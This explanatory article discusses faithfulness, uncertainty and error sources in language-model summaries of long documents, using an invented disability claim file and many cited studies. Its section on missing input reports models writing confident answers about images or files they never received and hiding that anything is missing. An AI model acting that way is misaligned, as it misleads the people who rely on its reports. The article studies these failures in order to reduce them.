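# Language-Model Summaries of Long Documents: Faithfulness to the Source and the Expression of Uncertainty

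## Faithfulness and uncertainty in a summary

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. People use such models to summarize patient records, case files, company filings and interview transcripts, usually because they don't have time to read the whole document. Older summarizing programs often copied sentences from the document. A copied sentence can mislead because of what the program left out, but it does appear in the source. A language model writes mostly in new wording, so any sentence in its summary may depart from the document while reading as smoothly as the rest.

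A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 100 words make about 130 tokens, based on the figures for the test passages in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024). The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. When a document exceeds the window, or when designers prefer smaller pieces, the system cuts it into chunks and processes each one separately.

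### A disability claim file

Take an invented claim for US disability benefits. A 52-year-old warehouse worker fell from a loading dock and hurt her back. Her file has 300 pages, or roughly 156,000 tokens if a page holds 400 words. Among them are these:

- The employer's accident report (page 4), with March 3 as the date of the fall.
- A scanned letter from her doctor (page 61), with March 13 as the date. The doctor lists gabapentin among her medicines without a reason, and tells her not to lift more than 10 pounds until a review in six weeks. The "1" in "10" is smudged and might be a 4.
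- A radiology report (page 88), in which the radiologist wrote "possible fracture" of a vertebra and advised an MRI scan.
- The transcript of an interview (pages 140 to 171). The claimant said that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, and that she went back to work for two weeks in April before the pain stopped her.
- A physical therapist's assessment (page 203), which refers to Appendix C for the results of lifting tests. Appendix C is not in the file.

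According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), a single applicant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, and around 80% of the material is unstructured. The report also cites an estimate that half of the evidence repeats reports of earlier visits. Some records still arrive by mail or fax, according to slides from *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), a National Academies workshop that the Social Security Administration sponsored. Some of the examiners who decide these claims already use IMAGEN, a program that finds and organizes the key medical evidence.

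### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and factual if every statement is true. When the source is wrong, a summary can be faithful without being factual. Suppose the clinic mixed up two patients, and the scan behind "possible fracture" shows someone else's spine. A summary that reports a possible fracture is faithful to the file but false about the claimant.

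A summary can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Bao and colleagues give the example of a summary that includes the words "water is odorless" when the source passage describes water that has a smell. They count this as a hallucination. Some researchers use that word for false statements about the world, and others use it for departures from the source. Here it means only a statement that the source contradicts or does not support.

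Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested how models handle false input. They replaced the facts in some short data records with false ones, then had nine models turn the records into sentences. One record put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, although its instructions were to use only the input and preserve every value. Such corrections were rare. False records lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The records held nine facts at most, though, so the result may not carry over to a 300-page file.

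An examiner has to judge the evidence as it stands, including its mistakes. A wrong date in a doctor's letter affects how far to trust the letter, and a summary that corrects the date without saying so removes that information. A system can instead reproduce the date and add a visible note that it looks wrong, so the reader loses nothing.

### Kinds of error

A source supports a statement when it entails the statement, meaning that if the source is true, the statement must be true as well. "She fell from the loading dock on March 3" entails "she fell in March" but not "she was careless". Since a source may support only part of a sentence, checkers usually split a summary into single statements, called claims, and verify each one separately.

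Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, base their formal definitions on entailment. The document supports a summary sentence if it entails that sentence, and contradicts it if it entails that the sentence is false. If neither holds, the sentence is an addition, and its status depends on knowledge outside the document. If the document and this outside knowledge together entail the sentence, it is true but the document alone does not establish it. If they do not entail it, Ding and colleagues class the sentence as fabricated.

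"She has not worked since the fall" is a contradiction, because the claimant described two weeks of work in April. "Tests confirmed her limits" is an unsupported addition, because the file does not show what the tests found.

Much of the literature instead sorts errors into intrinsic and extrinsic. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses material from the document and an extrinsic hallucination as one that brings in material from elsewhere. An intrinsic error in this sense need not contradict the document. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that mentions Khan only as a likely candidate and does not settle whether he had ever been mayor. Bao and colleagues use "intrinsic" only for contradictions, so figures from different papers are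 not exactly comparable.

Even so, additions far outnumber misreadings. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries that four systems of the time wrote of 500 BBC articles, and found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of them, mostly extrinsic. They also found that scores based on word overlap with a human-written summary barely correlate with faithfulness. Later models do far better. Ding and colleagues examined 2,044 sentences and found about 15% unfaithful, most of them fabricated. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the share was 6%. In summaries of whole books, 95% of the faithfulness errors were extrinsic, according to *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025).

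None of these counts includes omissions, which cannot be found by checking the summary's sentences against the source. Every summary leaves out most of its source, and an omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing information. The two weeks of work in April, for example, matter to a benefits examiner but probably much less to a surgeon. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence. A system could therefore get a perfect entailment score by copying only that sentence.

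The remaining kind of error distorts certainty or scope. The summary has the right people and events but changes how sure, general or lasting a statement is. *InFi-Check* (2026) gives an example in which a forecast that the year's cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion becomes a report that they reached it. In another, the summary says a man's last work was written in France, when the source says France and Italy. Models often drop hedges, which are words such as "should", "possible" and "suggests" that mark less than full certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), which grades summaries by checklist, has six questions on certainty, covering lost hedges, hypotheses presented as established facts, and one person's claims presented as general consensus.

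That drift matters most with interviews. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for a summary that presents a speaker's words as fact. Ding and colleagues, working largely with news, are more lenient. They let a summary state the content of a quotation with confidence if the quotation has a clear source, and require only anonymous reports to stay uncertain. The stricter rule is right for the claim file because the examiner has to test the claimant's account, even though its source is clear. Under the rules in the National Academies slides, her own statement of symptoms cannot establish that she has an impairment.

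Entailment also permits a summary to understate certainty but not to overstate it. "The patient possibly has a fracture" follows from "the patient certainly has a fracture", but not the reverse. Ding and colleagues therefore instruct their model judges (language models that grade the summaries) to accept wording less certain than the document's and to count more certain wording as fabricated. In a medical file, understatement can also do harm. If a summary weakens a firm finding of "no fracture" to "fracture unlikely", a doctor may order a scan the patient does not need.

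### Additions that are true

The doctor's letter mentions gabapentin without explaining it. A summary that calls it "a drug for nerve pain" adds something true, and perhaps useful, that is not in the file. Ding and colleagues call such sentences "Out-Dependent". In their example, the article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus putting on a green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters, which only a reader who knows golf can verify. About 9% of the sentences in their data were of this kind.

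Researchers disagree on whether a summary may add information that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues favored allowing such additions when they are true. Journalists evidently make them too, since 77% of the BBC's own one-line summaries contained something that the article did not support. In the same study, however, over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Bao and colleagues tried labeling additions "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome them, and "questionable" if they were disputed. Their annotators agreed fairly well on the clear cases (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well once "questionable" was an option (0.58). Ding and colleagues required annotators to cite a web page that proves the addition, which makes the labels firmer but does not settle whether a summary should include the addition.

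There is good reason to be strict when summarizing a claim file. Gabapentin treats epilepsy as well as nerve pain, so "She takes gabapentin for nerve pain" adds a diagnosis that nobody in the file has made. "She takes gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain" is true as a description of the drug, but a hurried reader will hardly notice the difference.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

Source uncertainty is doubt that the document itself expresses, such as a radiologist's "possible fracture". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, split such phrases into a cue ("possible") and a target ("fracture"), and sort the cues found in clinical notes into five levels: absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("cannot exclude"), indeterminate ("unclear") and not asserted, where the condition is only something to check for ("rule out"). A faithful summary must keep the target and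 its level, and identify by name or role the person who was in doubt. The level matters because a possible fracture may call for another scan, while a definite one may call for treatment. Counting hedge words does not reliably show whether a summary has kept the doubt. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between the number of hedges in a sentence and its certainty. A sentence can express doubt without a hedge word, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship".

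A file can also contain gaps and conflicts that no single source expresses doubt about. The employer dated the fall March 3 and the doctor dated it March 13, and the conflict appears only when someone reads both pages. The Social Security Administration's *How we consider evidence*, a federal regulation, distinguishes "insufficient" evidence, which lacks information needed for a decision, from "inconsistent" evidence, which conflicts with other evidence or with itself, or is ambiguous. When evidence is inconsistent, the agency first considers whether it can decide on what it has. When evidence is missing, or a conflict prevents a conclusion, it may go back to the doctor, request existing records, pay for a new examination or ask the claimant. To choose among these steps, an examiner needs a summary that gives both dates with their page numbers and names the missing appendix. Writing "possibly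 on March 13" would hide the conflict and imply a doubt that neither the employer nor the doctor expressed.

System uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the summarizing system has read the source correctly. The doctor presumably knew whether the limit was 10 pounds or 40, and the figure is in doubt only because of the smudge. A flag with a page number is useful here because it lets the reader check the scan. The system may also attach a confidence to the statement, in a number ("80%") or in words ("highly likely"). Such labels help only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements marked "80%" are correct. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes models as frequently overconfident, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites results suggesting that stated confidence comes more from imitating phrasing in the training text than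 from real uncertainty. Alternatively, the system can abstain from giving the figure, or from summarizing the lifting tests at all, and explain why.

The wording of a summary can leave the source of uncertainty unclear. "The claimant may have a fracture" could mean that a radiologist hedged, that two radiologists disagreed, or that the system could not read the page. The examiner would need an MRI if the radiologist hedged and a comparison of the reports if two radiologists disagreed. If the page was illegible to the system, she would only need to look at the scanned page.

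### A bad summary of the file

Here is the kind of summary that a careless system might produce:

> The claimant, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, fell from a loading dock on March 13 and fractured a vertebra. She takes gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain. She cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, and her doctor has told her not to lift more than 10 pounds. Tests of her lifting confirmed these limits. She has not worked since the fall.

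| In the summary | In the file | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fell on March 13 | March 3 (page 4) and March 13 (page 61) | Distortion of certainty: a conflict appears as a settled date |
| Fractured a vertebra | "Possible fracture", MRI advised (page 88) | Distortion of certainty; omission of the advice |
| A drug for nerve pain | The drug's name only (page 61) | Gray area: true, from outside the file |
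| Cannot sit for more than twenty minutes | The claimant's own statement in the interview | Distortion of certainty: a speaker's account appears as fact |
| Not to lift more than 10 pounds | Until a review in six weeks; digit smudged (page 61) | Distortion of scope; no flag on a doubtful reading |
| Tests confirmed these limits | Results in Appendix C, which is missing | Unsupported addition; omission of the gap |
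| Has not worked since the fall | Two weeks of work in April (interview) | Contradiction |

A spot check might well miss most of this. An examiner who looked up the date, the drug and the lifting limit would find all three in the doctor's letter on page 61, and might reasonably trust the rest. A more careful version could run as follows:

> The claimant, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, fell from a loading dock on March 3 (employer's report, page 4) or March 13 (doctor's letter, page 61). A radiologist reported a possible vertebral fracture and advised an MRI (page 88). She takes gabapentin. She said in an interview that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes and that she went back to work for two weeks in April. Her doctor told her not to lift more than 10 pounds until a review in six weeks, but the 10 is hard to read and may be 40 (page 61). Her lifting test results are missing from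 the file.

It is about 45 words longer than the bad summary, mostly because it gives page numbers, attributions and the limits of what the file can establish.

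## Scanned, transcribed, missing and contradictory input

Before a model can summarize the claim file, other programs have to turn it into text. They recognize characters on scanned pages, transcribe recordings, flatten tables into lines and sometimes delete repeated pages. The model often receives only the resulting text. If one of these programs reads the smudged "10" on page 61 as "40", a summary that gives the limit as 40 pounds is faithful to the model's input but may misstate the limit in the letter. A checker that compares the summary with the same recognized text will find no error.

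### Text recognition and page layout

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into characters. Some tools first locate the blocks on the page, then read text, tables and formulas separately. Others give the whole page to a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

Researchers have measured the effect of recognition errors mainly in retrieval systems, which search a collection for passages relevant to a question and give them to a model to answer it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, collected 8,561 page images from fields such as law, finance and administration, and 8,498 questions about them. They tested the same systems on expert-corrected text and on the raw output of six recognition tools. The systems scored 36.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer on the corrected text, 31.1 with the best tool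 (about 14% lower) and 14.5 with the worst. When the researchers added watermarks, stains and distorted letters to the pages, the most severe recognition errors cut most scores nearly in half. The tools date from 2024 and early 2025 and the answering models were small, so current systems may well lose less.

A tool's character error rate was a poor guide to how much harm its errors did. MinerU's output was closer to the correct text than Marker's, but searches found the relevant passage less often in MinerU's text. This makes sense, because one wrong digit in a lifting limit does more harm than a hundred missing commas.

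Layout also causes errors. The best tool overall, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored only 8.8 on the questions that required joining a paragraph split by a column or page break, compared with 18.7 for the corrected text. MinerU, which orders the blocks on a page by fixed rules, scored 17.8 on these questions but did much worse than Qwen on charts. Tables with merged cells lose structure when a tool converts them to Markdown, a plain-text format that cannot represent such cells. If a merged cell in a medication table says "stopped in May" and covers three drugs, the converted table may show those words beside the first drug only, and a faithful summary will then list the other two as current.

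A capable model can repair some recognition errors. In one test with severe errors, about half of a small model's correct answers came from passages that the recognizer had garbled, and a larger model did better. Repair depends on context, so a model may correct "fractuve" to "fracture" but can't tell from the doctor's sentence whether the limit is 10 or 40. Some retrieval systems skip text recognition in the search step and match the question directly against page images. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) reports claims that these systems are more robust.

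### Speech recognition

Speech recognition can add whole sentences that nobody spoke. The best-studied case is Whisper, a widely used model from OpenAI. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that one component of Whisper both writes the transcript and estimates whether the audio contains speech. This component chooses each word based on the sound and the words it has already written. When the sound offers little evidence, a fluent sentence can still receive a high probability, and the component writes it instead of leaving a gap.

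Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 86.88% of recordings without speech. They cut the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Other products may have the same fault, because developers trained models such as Distil-Whisper on Whisper's own transcripts (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026).

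Those rates come from clips of silence, music and noise, so they don't show how much of an ordinary interview is invented. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), a small study, provides more relevant evidence. Four of its 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented material. In one, Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much" into a woman's account of her mother's death. Another transcript ended with a subtitle credit.

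Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that certain invented phrases recur and compiled a list of them so they can be deleted after transcription. Such a list could catch the subtitle credit but is unlikely to catch the sentence about the wife, which reads like something a person might say in an interview.

Pauses appear to raise the risk that a speech recognizer will invent text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes higher hallucination rates for speakers who pause longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. A claimant in pain may also pause a lot. If the recognizer fills one of her silences with "I can manage most days", a faithful summary will report that she said so and cite the transcript page, where an examiner will find the sentence. Only the recording would expose the error,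 so each passage of a transcript needs a time stamp to let the examiner find the matching audio.

### Repeated pages

Much of a disability file repeats reports of earlier visits. A program that deletes near-identical pages saves space but may delete the one copy in which a clinician changed a dose. If the program keeps every copy, a remark made once may appear ten times, and a model may give it the weight of ten observations.

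An experiment in *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the models of that time were poor at identifying points that recur across documents. The researchers gave five models sets of two to ten short news articles or conversations. They first asked for the points on a topic, then only for those that appeared in more than one document. Under the second instruction, the share of wrong points rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In a sample of the news summaries that the researchers read, roughly 60% to 67% of the errors under that instruction were points that the documents did not share.

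### Missing files and unreadable pages

When an upload fails, the model may receive only a request such as "summarize the attached radiology report", which is enough for it to write a typical radiology report. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested models on questions about images after removing the images, calls a description of something the user never supplied a "mirage". It warns that after a failed upload, models produce a mirage without indicating that anything is missing.

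OpenAI tested its own models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, after removing every image. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training behind the change, in which the company gave GPT-5 tasks with essential input missing and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

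The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, separates prompts with strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. Under strict rules, GPT-5.1 failed the test 34.3% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.2, failed 88.8% of the time. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 putting the format rule ahead of declining to answer. That can only be part of the cause, because the failure rate also rose under lenient rules, from 34.1% to 54%. Still, the result is a reason to design summary templates that allow for missing information. A compulsory box for the lifting limit, for example, should accept "not in the file".

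Open models vary just as much. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine models with blanks in place of images, and the models declined to answer in 47.8% of cases. In another 28.1%, they made up an answer even though the researchers' measurements showed that the blank had registered inside the model and affected its output. Larger models in the same family did this more often, while the newer Qwen3-VL models declined in 93% to 98% of cases.

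Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the fault to training. Call the question Q, the image V and the answer A. The best model that ignores the image has a training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) higher than the best model that uses it by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures how unpredictable the answer is, first given the question alone and then given the image as well. If most questions about spine scans have the same answer, the difference is close to zero, and training barely penalizes a model for not looking. Nor does ordinary training data include blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with one.

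Ahmed and colleagues therefore added such images to the training of ten open models, with a refusal as the correct response. On test images that were blank or wrong, the rate of made-up answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind. In the claim file, that would be another patient's spine scan, the mistake a human reader is also least likely to notice. However, the training also led one model to wrongly decline 3.5% to 25% of questions about valid images across four training runs.

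### Topics the file never covers

A complete file may contain nothing on the topic a summary is meant to cover. For example, an examiner might ask for the evidence on a claimant's mental health when nobody in the file mentions it. In 2024, Belem and colleagues asked for summaries of topics that were related to the documents but absent from them, and told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing relevant was present. How often they did so ranged from 20.65% (GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations) to 71.08% (Llama 3.1 70B on news), and fell as the number of documents grew.

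The top scores from 2026 look far better. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested models on 204 claims about figures that a company never discussed in a given transcript. One claim put DocuSign's carbon emissions for a quarter at 8,700 metric tons. The transcript appeared among others, many of which gave similar figures for other companies, and the only correct answer was "not mentioned".

| Model | Correct answers |
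|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.3% |

Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it used retrieval tools to search the text as a file, while the other models had to read it all at once.

These scores do not measure progress since 2024, because the tasks differ. A request to check a specific claim suggests that there may be a mismatch, whereas a request for a summary implies that there is something to summarize. The benchmark also does not measure how often a model overlooks a figure that is in the source. Every correct answer is "not mentioned", so a model that gave this reply to everything would score 100%. For an examiner, a wrong "no evidence of depression" could be worse than an invented detail, because it gives her no passage to check.

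### Conflicts within a file

Some conflicts come from processing. A fleck of dirt beside a "3" can turn March 3 into March 13, so the scan is the first thing to check. Others come from copying. Suppose a nurse wrote "not working" in March and colleagues pasted the line into their notes for April and May, but the claimant said in her interview that she worked for two weeks in April. All three notes rest on what the nurse wrote in March, when the claimant was indeed off work, so they shouldn't count as three separate sources against the interview. A summary can remove most of the conflict by dating the remark to March.

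The two dates of the fall are harder, because neither page shows which is right. A system that picks one without saying so will sometimes be correct, and picking is reasonable when a later document expressly corrects an earlier one, provided the summary mentions the correction. Otherwise, the choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as page order. Combining the versions is worse, because averaging the dates gives March 8, which nobody reported, and "10 to 40 pounds" would look like a range the doctor had set. Reporting both versions, as the careful summary of the file did, leaves the choice to the examiner. She will not want every trivial discrepancy, so a system might put conflicts that could affect the decision in the summary and list the rest separately.

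The experiments described so far do not show which of these a model will do, because Belem and colleagues used documents without contradictions and the false records in Kochelka and colleagues' study gave only one value for each fact. There is some reason to doubt that a model will report a conflict. It must first notice that two distant passages concern the same fact, and the difficulty models had in finding shared points suggests that this step can fail. A model that notices the conflict may still not report it, since Hong and Quan's models often registered that an image was blank and answered anyway.

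### An account of the input

A system can attach a short account of what it received and how well it could read it. Hetzscholdt, in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, a 2026 essay that Claude wrote, calls this an "ingestion receipt". For the claim file it might look like this:

> This summary draws on 297 of the 300 pages received, because pages 44, 45 and 212 are illegible. The lifting limit on page 61 was read as "10" with low confidence and may be "40". Page 203 refers to Appendix C, which is not in the file. The interview transcript has text at 14:20, where the recording is silent, so the summary does not use that text. 131 pages repeat earlier ones, but four of them differ from the earlier version in a number or date. The fall is dated March 3 on page 4 and March 13 on page 61.

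Ordinary software should produce the page counts by comparing the pages in the file with the pages that yielded text, because the summarizing model may not notice that anything is missing. The summary's claims should then cover only the pages read. If three pages of a 300-page file are illegible, "no evidence on mental health" should become "no evidence on mental health in the 297 pages read".

Recognition confidence is most useful for individual numbers, dates and names, because a page average would hide a smudged digit. For speech, Whisper can assign a high probability to a sentence nobody spoke, so the system also needs a separate test of whether anyone was speaking. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal signals contain enough information for a fairly simple detector.

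The list of conflicts will be the least complete part, because a program finds a conflict only if it compares the right passages. "No conflicts found" is therefore too broad. From "No conflicts found among dates, doses and work history", the examiner can see what the system compared and check the rest herself.

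## How systems read long documents and where accuracy falls

Once the claim file is in text form, a system has to process about 156,000 tokens with a model. Many models can take in that much at once. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which have windows of a million tokens, on whole novels, the longest close to 600,000 tokens. A system can still lose much of the information in a text that fits in the window, and some systems split such texts anyway. Systems use five main designs, each of which can lose different information.

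### Five ways to read the file

The simplest design gives the model the whole file with one instruction. The model can then compare page 4 with page 61 directly, but it can also overlook either page, and nothing in the summary will show that it did. If the file exceeds the context window, the system has to cut something. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) did this in *GAVEL*, a test of legal summaries, by removing text from the end of each document, where settlements usually appear in the lawsuits they used.

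In hierarchical merging, the system summarizes each chunk, joins neighboring summaries up to a length limit, and summarizes the joined text. It repeats the joining and summarizing until one summary is left. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) used chunks of 8,000 tokens on court files that averaged 156,447 tokens, almost exactly the length of the claim file. Chunks of that size would divide the claim file into 20 pieces of about 15 pages each. If each chunk summary takes 1,000 tokens, eight of them fit into one merge, so 20 summaries become three and the three become one. The model never has to read much at a time, but it writes the final summary from earlier summaries alone.

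To produce a running summary, the model summarizes the first chunk of the document, then rewrites that summary using the second chunk, and so on to the end, usually under a fixed length limit. Details from the early pages reach the final summary only if every later rewrite keeps them.

In a retrieval design, a search program selects the passages that match a query, and the model summarizes only those. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) built such summaries of books with one query for each aspect of the story. The summary omits any relevant passage that the search misses. A query about work history might not find the two weeks in April if the claimant said only "I tried going back for a bit". The search can also miss material that nobody knows to ask for, such as Appendix C when the examiner has never heard of it.

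An agent is a model that chooses its next step and has tools to carry it out. The agent in *GAVEL* can list the documents, read up to 10,000 tokens at a time, search for word patterns, and add or correct entries in a checklist of facts. It must attach the exact source wording and its location to each entry. Such an agent can return to page 4 after reading page 61, but it misses whatever it never opens. Its context window also fills up. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a common solution, in which the agent summarizes what it has gathered and continues from the summary. The agent then has the same weaknesses as a system that keeps a running summary.

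### Loss through repeated merging

If each of three levels of merging keeps 90% of the important points, about 73% remain at the end (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). To keep 90% overall, each level would have to keep about 96.5%. A running summary multiplies the losses more often. With 20 chunks, a point from the first chunk goes through 19 rewrites, and if each rewrite keeps 98% of the points, only about 68% of those from the first chunk remain. Real losses vary from point to point. The back injury comes up in many chunks and will almost certainly be kept, but the two weeks of work come up only once and could be dropped at any level.

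Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, measured how much information running summaries lose. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read 338 scientific papers in up to 25 chunks of 500 tokens, with the summary also limited to 500 tokens. According to a model judge, the papers supported 98% of the claims in the final summaries. The researchers then gave a model only the final summary and asked it multiple-choice questions that drew on several sections of the paper. In 68% of cases, it answered that it had too little information. It scored 31 out of 100 after a penalty for wrong guesses, and 17 on details from the third to seventh chunks. Checking the summaries' claims against the papers would not have revealed this missing information.

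Much of this loss came from lack of space, since increasing the limit from 500 to 2,000 tokens raised the score from 31 to 64. Training helped about as much. Jeong and colleagues rewarded the summarizer at each step for keeping what later questions would need, and it scored 66 with the 500-token limit. Training it to imitate good summaries did harm, because errors built up over the 25 updates, and the papers supported only 75% of the resulting claims.

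Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, distinguished the loss from compressing once from the loss from compressing repeatedly. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, eight agents each played one round and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, based on the previous note and their own round. In another, the agents had the same limit but could also read the full record of earlier rounds when writing their notes. On the games where the chain of notes lost most, access to the record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. It also raised the share of facts about the rules in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes from 24% to 47%. Telling the agents to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

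The game's players had to work out the rules for themselves, whereas the claim file states the doctor's lifting limit. The closest parallel in the file is the conflict over the date of the fall. When the model summarizes pages 1 to 15, it has no particular reason to keep March 3, because it has not yet seen March 13. If it drops the date, no later merge can reveal the conflict. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, makes the general point that a system can recover a dropped detail only if it has kept the original text.

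Merging can also carry false statements forward, because the chunk summaries become the source material for the next level. Ou and Lapata therefore added passages from the original document to the merging steps. They tested this on 151 court files and 194 books, using two Llama 3.1 models. Some versions replaced the chunk summaries with source passages, while others gave the model both. On nearly every measure, the best score came from a version that used source passages rather than from plain merging. Replacing the summaries raised one faithfulness score for books by about 10 points with the smaller model, although that score measures agreement with the source and so favors text built from the source's own sentences. The version that most often scored best gave the model both and used a separate program to pick out key sentences. The summaries seem to have helped with coverage and the passages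 with faithfulness.

A system that goes back to the source can still leave out important points. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that lists the points missing from its summaries and then reinserts them. The number of missing points stayed high on every pass and tended to rise, partly because the check was deliberately strict and partly because the system rewrote each summary from scratch, so a restored point could drop out again.

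### Whole text, chunks and agents compared

Dou and colleagues compared three of the designs by having 12 models, mostly from 2025, summarize 100 US civil rights cases, 20 at each of five lengths from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. An evaluation model compared each summary with one written by a legal expert, using a checklist of 26 kinds of information.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3, meaning that about two-thirds of the details it gave matched the expert's summary, and it gave a little over half of the details that the expert had included. A true detail that the expert left out also lowers precision, so the unmatched third is not all hallucination. Gemini nearly always gave the correct filing date (0.97 out of 1) but scored 0.12 or less on each of three items about settlements, which are rare and tend to come late in the documents.

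The three models with million-token windows scored 4 to 11 points lower overall on the longest cases than on the shortest. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the longest cases, but its score on the shortest was lower than theirs. Part of the decline may come from the length of the models' summaries. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800, which left less room for the same facts.

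When a model read the cases 16,000 tokens at a time and updated the checklist after each chunk, recall was 28 points higher than in the summaries of the five best models. The comparison is not quite fair, because a checklist, unlike a summary, can grow as long as necessary. The method also carried wrong entries from one chunk to the next.

A fairer comparison comes from the test in which every method had to fill in the checklist directly from the documents:

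| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one window | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 |
| Agents, one for each item | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 |
| Chunk by chunk | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 |

With the same small model, agents did better than chunk-by-chunk reading and used 59% fewer tokens, although they found fewer of the relevant details. The result in the first row comes from a different model, GPT-4.1, so it doesn't prove that reading the whole text is the best design. A single agent responsible for all 26 items performed poorly, which is a reason to give an agent narrow questions, such as "What lifting limits does the file contain?", instead of the whole summary at once.

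### Position in the input

A model may also use some parts of its input better than others, a tendency known as positional bias. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) examines whether summaries are less faithful to the middle of the input than to its beginning and end.

The researchers needed an automatic checker, so they first tested several on eight datasets in which people had marked summaries as faithful or unfaithful. GPT-4o did best when it read the full source, with a balanced accuracy of 64.1%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful cases, so guessing would score 50%. Reordering the source documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7.8 points, so it had a positional bias of its own. For the main analysis, the researchers used MiniCheck, a cheaper model that scored 63.3% when it checked each document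 separately.

The researchers then analyzed summaries from six datasets. Four had five documents or sections per summary, with about 800 to 5,800 words in total. The fifth had ten news articles, and the sixth had 100 documents with about 88,000 words. The researchers scored each summary sentence against the document that best supported it, so skipping a document did not count as an error. In the four smaller datasets, most models were more faithful to the first and last documents than to the middle ones, which gives a U-shaped curve. With the ten news articles, the curve was closer to a straight line. With 100 documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle documents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to them.

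Next, Wan and colleagues moved the most important documents to the start, middle or end of the input and had GPT-4o summarize them again. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Dataset | Original order | Important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
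| MultiXScience (short scientific texts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Placing the important documents in the middle gave the worst results in two of the datasets and, by a small margin, the best in two others. In SummHay, results were 22 points better with the important documents at the end than at the start. The checker is wrong often enough that differences of a point or two mean little, but the SummHay gap is hard to dismiss. Wan and colleagues think models concentrate on the end when the input is very long.

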